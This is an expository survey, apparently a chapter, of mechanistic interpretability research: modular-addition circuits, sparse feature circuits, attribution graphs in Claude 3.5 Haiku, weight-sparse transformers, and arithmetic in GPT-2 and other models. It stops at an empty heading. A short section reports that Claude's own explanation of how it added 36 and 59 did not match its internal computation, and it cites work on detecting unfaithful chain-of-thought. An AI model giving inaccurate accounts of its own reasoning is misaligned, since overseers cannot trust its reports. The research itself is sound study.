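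### One algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that some problems split into smaller ones. For example, instead of adding 9 and 5 modulo 12, we can add them modulo 3 and modulo 4. Both results are 2, and the only hour that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by both 3 and 4 is 2, so the answer is 2.

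Waves can also group numbers by remainder. At frequency 4 on a 12-hour clock, each hour advances the wave by a third of a turn, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 all land at the same point. These hours all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and mathematicians call such a group a coset. A neuron that responds to this point detects a remainder of 2, and a neuron at frequency 3 can do the same for remainders on division by 4.

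The method doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime and so can't be split. But at frequency 20, a step of 3 comes to 60/59 of a turn, so 10, 13, 16 and 19 land close together, though not in the same place. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. In their algorithm, a network uses neurons at several frequencies to mark approximate cosets that contain the answer. It adds up the marks, and the right answer gets the most. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

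In tests on clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted. The input to most first-layer neurons was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, and replacing the neurons with such waves usually left accuracy unchanged. For addition modulo 66, where the modulus is composite, networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

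McCracken and colleagues allow that the clock and pizza circuits may be very different in detail. They compare them to two versions of a search program that visit the same places in the same order but store them differently. In Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally at all. Their argument starts from the input to a first-layer neuron:

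cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If the two phases φ and ψ are equal, the neuron depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice their midpoint. A layer of such neurons receives the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. If the phases are unrelated, the layer receives both points separately, and the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock algorithm would need a circle on which all pairs of numbers with the same sum share a point, and this kind of neuron can't produce one.

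In networks with ordinary attention, the phases were mostly equal and the shape was a disc. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation within one frequency. The researchers found this even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

The evidence that the two types are the same is weaker than this suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated the two older measurements. Neither measurement always separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention, but in their statistical comparison they rated the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". They also found that, with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons respond partly to a + b directly, as the clock algorithm requires. The networks called clocks probably do much more averaging than Zhong and colleagues thought, along with some multiplication.

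### How finely to describe the steps

Like the two pupils who find 7 + 8 in different ways, the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two depending on how much detail the description includes:

| Description of the steps | Are the clock and the pizza the same? |
|---|---|
| Mark groups of numbers that contain the answer, then pick the number with the most marks | yes |
| Put the numbers on circles, find the direction of the sum, then score each answer | yes |
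| The same, but include how the network finds the direction | no |
| The same, but also include which frequencies it uses | no, and two clocks may differ too |

Causal abstraction doesn't choose a row, because one network can pass its test at several levels.

The levels are useful for different predictions. The first description predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, for both clocks and pizzas. To predict that a network will be least certain about 9 + 3, we need to know that it averages. So the distinction between clock and pizza is still useful even if both papers by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and their colleagues are right about a shared algorithm.

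The choice of coordinates can also hide a familiar algorithm. Some earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime had found all frequencies in use, without the sparse pattern seen in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looks for waves after arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size. Modulo 13, every number from 1 to 12 is a power of 2, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 12, as on an ordinary clock. For instance, 5 is 2⁹ and 6 is 2⁵, since 512 and 32 leave remainders of 5 and 6. Their product is 2¹⁴, which is the same as 2², or 4, and this matches the remainder of 5 × 6 = 30.

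### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is the simplest case of group multiplication. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The turns of a clock hand form one group, and the 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another. The order of the operations matters for the cards but not for the clock hand.

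Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn one algorithm for every group:

1. Turn the operations a and b into matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined operation ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal of the result. This sum, the trace, is largest when c is ab.

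Such a set of matrices is called a representation of the group. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier solution is a special case. In a network trained on the five-card group, traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Other networks used other representations, and which ones they learned seemed arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues call this "weak universality", meaning that networks learn different circuits based on the same principle.

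Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some smaller group. Many neurons answer a question such as "does the card in position 1 end up in position 5?" Suppose the five positions have the codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds two numbers:

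- the code for where the first shuffle puts the card from position 1
- minus the code for the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to position 5

If the first shuffle puts the card in position 2, and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the answer is yes. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in position 4 to position 5, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the answer is no. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. The answers to all 25 such questions identify the shuffle.

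These two accounts can give the same scores. We can write a shuffle as a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 wherever a card moves from one position to another. Each entry in the product of two such matrices then gives the answer to one of the 25 questions. The trace in step 3 counts how many cards ab and c put in the same place. Clean answers to the 25 questions would let a network score c by the same count, so we can't tell which account is right from a good fit to the logits. The accounts differ in how the network gets the answers. It multiplies in one, while in the other it adds and then takes what amounts to an absolute value, much as with the clock and the pizza. Stander and colleagues also found neurons tied to other smaller groups, for which it is harder to translate one account into the other.

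In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) set out to combine the two readings. They describe a "ρ-set circuit", where ρ is the usual symbol for a representation. They also give compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum for its accuracy. This is a stricter test than a good fit, because an explanation that leaves out something important will usually give a weaker guarantee.

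McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues, and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. Their evidence came only from modular addition and card-like shuffles, not from the many groups in between, such as a group of 21 operations where the result depends on the order in which they are applied. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses that group in experiments, but follows Chughtai and colleagues in describing what the networks have to learn as representations, which here are three-dimensional.

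## Circuits made of features rather than heads

In networks trained only to add hours on a clock or to combine card shuffles, researchers could identify what most neurons respond to. This is harder in a language model, because one neuron or attention head often serves several unrelated purposes. For example, some induction heads in GPT-2 small copy repeated text in one prompt and help to locate a repeated name in another, so a label that describes a head's role in one circuit may be wrong for another.

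Researchers call these parts polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the overlap of feature directions that compiled transformers avoid. Suppose a made-up model stores three features in the activations of two neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Legal terms | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Basketball | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning. But if the features rarely occur together, we can still tell them apart. If the two activations are −1 and 1.74, multiplying them by the numbers in each row and adding the products gives −1 for French, about 2 for legal terms and about −1 for basketball. If we replace the negative results with 0, only legal terms remain, with a strength of about 2.

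### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of such directions from a model's activations. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature, and the f in front of it is how strongly that feature is active. b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part the features fail to capture. Training keeps the error small while pushing most of the strengths to 0, so only a few features are active at a time. Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so researchers label them afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts that activate them.

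A transcoder is built much like a sparse autoencoder, which describes what a model stores at one point using only a few active features. The transcoder also uses only a few active features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to build circuits in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained a separate autoencoder for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The circuits' nodes are features at particular token positions, together with the autoencoders' error terms, which they kept so that the parts still add up to the model's real activations.

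To choose the nodes, they estimated how much the score would change if each node took its value from another prompt. They multiplied the difference between the node's two values by the average gradient of the score at ten points between them. They kept the nodes with large estimated effects, then did the same for edges.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a single error node is a whole vector that can carry a lot of information. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

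Much of the neurons' apparent disadvantage in circuit size seems to come from where researchers measured them. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they studied, including the output of an MLP block, where the block's second matrix has already mixed its units together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used the units inside the block, before that matrix. On the same tasks in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this made circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly matching the features of a sparse autoencoder, though neurons may still be hard to label.

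Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, so that the circuit would be small enough to read. They describe two routes through it. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the start of a clause like "that the managers like" help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause. This is a plausible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour came from parts that the description leaves out.

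In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether the labels were good enough to act on. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to be about gender. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%.

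### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further and replaced all of a model's MLP blocks with features. Their method produces an attribution graph, which describes how the model arrived at one token on one prompt:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
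2. Substitute it for the MLP blocks. The result is the replacement model, which still uses the original attention heads.
3. Adapt the replacement model to one prompt. Run the original model, store its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold them fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP output, add an error node that supplies the difference.
4. Work backwards from the output and calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to every later feature.
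5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.
7. Change the features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

Step 4 is simple because step 3 holds attention and normalisation constant and the MLP blocks are gone, so the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. An edge between two features is the activation of the earlier one times the weight connecting it to the later one. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" gets its input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and an error node that contributes −0.2. The edges are 2, 1.2 and −0.2, so the total input is 3. The feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

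The error nodes also make the adapted model's output exactly equal to the original's by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. The replacement model in step 2 is a harder test because it has no error nodes. The replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded very easy prompts and those the original got wrong.

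Pruning also loses information. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that features and tokens supplied 87% of the input to the nodes that mattered, and the rest came from errors and pruned nodes. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by finding the state and then its capital, or by having memorised a link between the two cities.

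In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital". Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues chose these groups before changing their activations in the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero.

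| Intervention | What changed |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | the model answered "Sacramento" |

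We should expect the last result if the model looks up the capital of whichever state the first step supplies. On its own, that result would also fit a model in which "California" features simply promote "Sacramento". The first two results therefore matter because they show that the original model's answer depends on two partly separate routes. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps, so "find the state, then its capital" describes only part of what the model does on this prompt.

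Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in a version of Llama 3.1 trained for chat, using neurons instead of transcoder features. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups that matched the earlier categories. They already knew the categories when they chose the neurons, which makes the match less surprising. The interventions are better evidence. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Two different models therefore seem to use similar steps, carried out by different parts.

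Arora and colleagues adjusted only one of these neurons, the same one each time, across 50 questions of this kind. This usually changed the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

### Planning a rhyme

The second example is a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had picked out possible rhymes before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme, as a model that predicts one word at a time could do.

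At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line. The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the word "like", several words before "rabbit", where they promoted the start of a comparison.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activating one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that the line could end in "habit", which a choice made at the last word would not explain.

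When the researchers activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. It usually changed the rest of the line to fit the ending. In one poem, activating "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may not have had a feature for the planned word.

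### What an attribution graph describes

The nodes of an attribution graph belong to the replacement model, so even if the graph gives the right steps, it may misdescribe the parts that carry them out. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer, because one feature can write directly to all later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read and still leads from Copenhagen to Denmark. But if the original model repeatedly strengthens the signal, the shorter graph has the wrong causal structure.

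Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. Goodfire, an interpretability company, replicated the method on a simple mechanism and also saw hints that different sparse substitutes may break up a computation in different ways. (Whether a feature circuit is unique even for one behaviour is a question for "Many circuits for one behaviour".)

Interventions on the original model reduce this problem but don't remove it. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on features before that layer has to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same small changes in the original model and in a replacement model adapted to the prompt, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects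 were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs may be right about the broad steps even where many individual edges are wrong.

Holding attention fixed leaves a larger gap, because the attribution graph doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph for this prompt only has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally". The older work on weight matrices could explain why the head attended there. Similarly, graphs for multiple-choice questions show the model copying the letter "B" but not how it identified B as correct.

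Error nodes can also hide the computation. In a graph for a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs leave out inactive features too, although a model's answer can depend on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it invents an answer may require knowing what switched these features off.

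Another difficulty is that the graph covers one prompt. Features can be so specific that the same step uses different ones on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Of 27 features in the shared, multilingual part of the computation, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The step generalised better than the list of nodes in this case, since swapping in features for synonyms, found on an English prompt, still produced a synonym in each language.

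Grouping features into supernodes makes it easier to see what such prompts have in common, but someone has to judge which differences to ignore. Studying the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every input, could in principle avoid relying on single prompts, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect on real text. This approach worked better for two-digit addition, which "Comparing years and adding numbers in language models" covers.

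Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, so the cases show that the model performs certain computations, but not how often.

### Attention and other extensions

Researchers have since tried to supply the missing explanation of attention. A 2025 follow-up from the same group, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, added a way to trace attention scores back to pairs of features. The results are often still complicated, because many heads can jointly move one piece of information. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. In one comparison, this reduced the number of heads that accounted for 80% of the attribution passing through attention from more than forty to five.

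Most of the 2026 work extends the graphs to new kinds of model or input. Anthropic had released open-source tools for the method in 2025, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted them to Gemma 3, a model that takes images and text. A graph for one simple question about an image took 20 minutes to compute on a high-end GPU. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected sentences of a model's written reasoning, to look for places where the text does not match the internal computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to a model that generates images. It still holds attention fixed, and calls explaining attention a separate and harder problem.

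### Transformers trained to have small circuits

Another way to avoid the replacement model is to train a transformer that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

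They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations. The circuits' nodes are small: a single neuron, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value, or one point where a component reads or writes a coordinate of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with every other node fixed at its mean. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance on the task.

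One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

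One neuron stores where the string opened and another stores which mark opened it, and the algorithm requires both. This mapping from the algorithm's variables to neurons is almost as direct as in a compiled program, although training produced it. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main parts to the rest of the network, and some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

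A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests a mistake that the model should make. In a simplified version where each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15, we get:

| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Closing brackets |
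|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| Nested, short | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one, wrongly |

The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. These are strong tests of the algorithm because they check its predictions of the model's mistakes on new inputs. The circuit was messier than the one for quotation marks. The researchers had to merge some redundant nodes by hand, and 283 edges connect its six main channels to the rest of the network.

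Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models.

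It is less clear what these circuits reveal about ordinary dense models. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so they may take a similar average, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between the sparse model and a dense one at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

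Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They object that the features in feature circuits may reflect the researchers' choice of abstraction as well as the model's own computation. A sparse model connected by bridges to a dense one has a similar weakness, because it is a substitute trained to match the dense model. A successful translation shows that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark in a usable form, but not that it finds and copies the mark in the same two steps as the sparse model.

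*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares individual weights in sparse and dense transformers. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models.

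## Comparing years and adding numbers in language models

The account of the indirect-object circuit leaves out the MLP blocks. Arithmetic is a better task for studying them because they perform most of the computation. There are also only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, so researchers can run a model on all of them and plot exactly which sums activate each part.

### Predicting when a war ended

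Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. It splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so it only has to predict the last two digits. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, wrote 10,000 sentences like this one, using 120 nouns for things that last, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". They scored the model by

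(total probability of later years) − (total probability of the start year and earlier years)

The score can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817. The probabilities jump just after the start year and fall again 15 to 20 years later, probably because few wars in the training text last longer.

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, working backwards from the logits. They took the replacement values from the same sentences with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. Nearly every year comes after 01, so a component that normally rules out early years stops doing so when it gets these values.

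The circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11. At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the start year and copy it. For 1732, their output raises the logit of "32" the most. The answer "32" would be wrong, but the MLP blocks use the heads' output as their input. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of all the later years, and block 11 mostly raises those of the next fifty. Block 8 works mainly through later blocks. Patching its direct effect on the logits lowered the score by 14%, while patching its effect through later blocks lowered it by 39%. For block 10, the drops were 56% and 16%.

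When everything outside the circuit received its values from the 01 sentences, the score was 0.727, or about 89% of the full model's. When only the circuit received them, the score was −0.366. The score would be negative if the model then acted as though the war began in 1701, because it would give probability to all the years between 1701 and the real start. This greater-than circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. Goodfire chose it as the simple mechanism on which to try circuit tracing because it depends heavily on MLP blocks.

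### A rule spread over many neurons

Hanna and colleagues could patch most of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 with almost no effect. None of the remaining neurons computes "greater than" alone, and none could, because the correct pattern of logits has a different shape for every start year. Each active neuron adds a fixed pattern to the logits, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker.

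Several neurons can still produce the rule together. Suppose a model chooses among the years 20, 40, 60 and 80. When the start year is 20 or later, neuron A activates and lowers the logit of 20. Neurons B and C do the same for 40 and 60.

| Start year | Active neurons | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | A | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | A, B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
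| 70 | A, B, C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each neuron lowers the score of one year, and together they lower the scores of exactly the years that come too early. The real neurons are much less tidy, each raising the scores of some years and lowering those of others. When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons in block 10, they got a rough version of the same staircase, which became sharper as they included more neurons.

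We could describe this made-up model as comparing the start year with three cut-offs or as looking up a stored row for each start year. It is also unclear which description fits GPT-2. The vectors that enter its MLP blocks are arranged in order of start year, which suggests some representation of size. But removing the dimensions that show this order hardly changed the model's performance, and removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the score only to 0.647. Hanna and colleagues could not rule out that the MLP blocks have simply memorised which years come after each start year.

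### Prompts that trigger the wrong comparison

Testing the circuit on other prompts gives a better idea of what it does. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but this rose to 90.3% when Hanna and colleagues added another MLP block and two more heads.

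They also found prompts on which the circuit gives the wrong answer. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right continuation is a number below 32, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts higher ones. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. So the circuit raises the probabilities of numbers above the given one, whether or not the sentence calls for a higher number. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where a higher number would be right, the model uses different heads and MLP blocks and repeats "32".

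### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For addition, researchers have proposed several algorithms. Lindsey and colleagues based theirs on an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To label the features, they plotted how active each one was at the equals sign for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The graph has two main routes:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the numbers | near 36, near 57 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
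| Lookup features | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Features for the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The two routes then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The method works as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5. No step has to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes whatever a carry would add.

The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a unit adds a number that depends on the first operand to one that depends on the second, and becomes active when the total is above 0. For such a unit,

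total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right is positive too. The unit therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. A unit can detect one particular combination, such as a 6 with a 9, and later units can then collect all the combinations that give the same result.

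Interventions on the original model suggest that the routes are partly separate. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit route weakened, the "near 92" features stayed mostly the same, and the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the new last digit matches 9 + 9, which ends in 8. But suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the new last digits may be partly due to chance. The answer 98 is also odd because 88 ends in 8 too and is closer to 92. The model must have other information about size, and the graph includes a route of intermediate precision.

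Addition is also the case where the researchers could interpret the transcoder's weights without relying on single prompts. In a smaller, 18-layer model, they took the 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit sums and found that most of the connections among them matched what the plots showed about when each feature was active.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active well outside arithmetic prompts. In one text, a citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval of about 39 minutes started at minute 6. This reuse is hard to explain if the model had only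 memorised sums written with a plus sign.

### Claude's own account of the sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens. The researchers made an attribution graph for the one-word answer and found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

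The model's own explanation is a third description, besides the circuit and the algorithm inferred from it. It describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, and it is partly right about Claude, which does seem to have memorised the sum of 6 and 9. But the graph shows no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add by a different process, so the two need not match. Claude might well carry the 1 if it wrote the sum out column by column, but here it had already given the answer in one step.

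### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts from how models represent numbers. It covers three models, which were tested on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia (6.9 billion) got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) got 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that a model stores a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods.

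```
a,  cos(2πa/T),  sin(2πa/T)     for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

A point that moves around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, so the researchers call this a generalised helix. To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number and patched in a vector for the original number. The real vector raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer. A vector rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from nine powers of the original number raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

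The algorithm adds the angles on each circle, as small transformers do for modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | is 95 or 195 |

The line rules out 195. The shorter periods help to separate neighbouring numbers, as the extra frequencies do in modular addition. For example, 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 36° apart on the circle with period 10.

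In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP blocks gave 95% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark then selected about 1% of the neurons and fixed the rest at their means, and the model could still complete 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs to the selected neurons with values calculated from waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

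Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as the clock algorithm requires. A model that averages the two points, as in the pizza algorithm, could also produce a helix for the sum. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the model puts the numbers on circles and finds the direction of the sum than for any particular way of finding it. They also found that the helix for the sum explained less of what Llama 3.1 does, and they allow that a model may use the clock algorithm together with other methods.

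### A bag of heuristics

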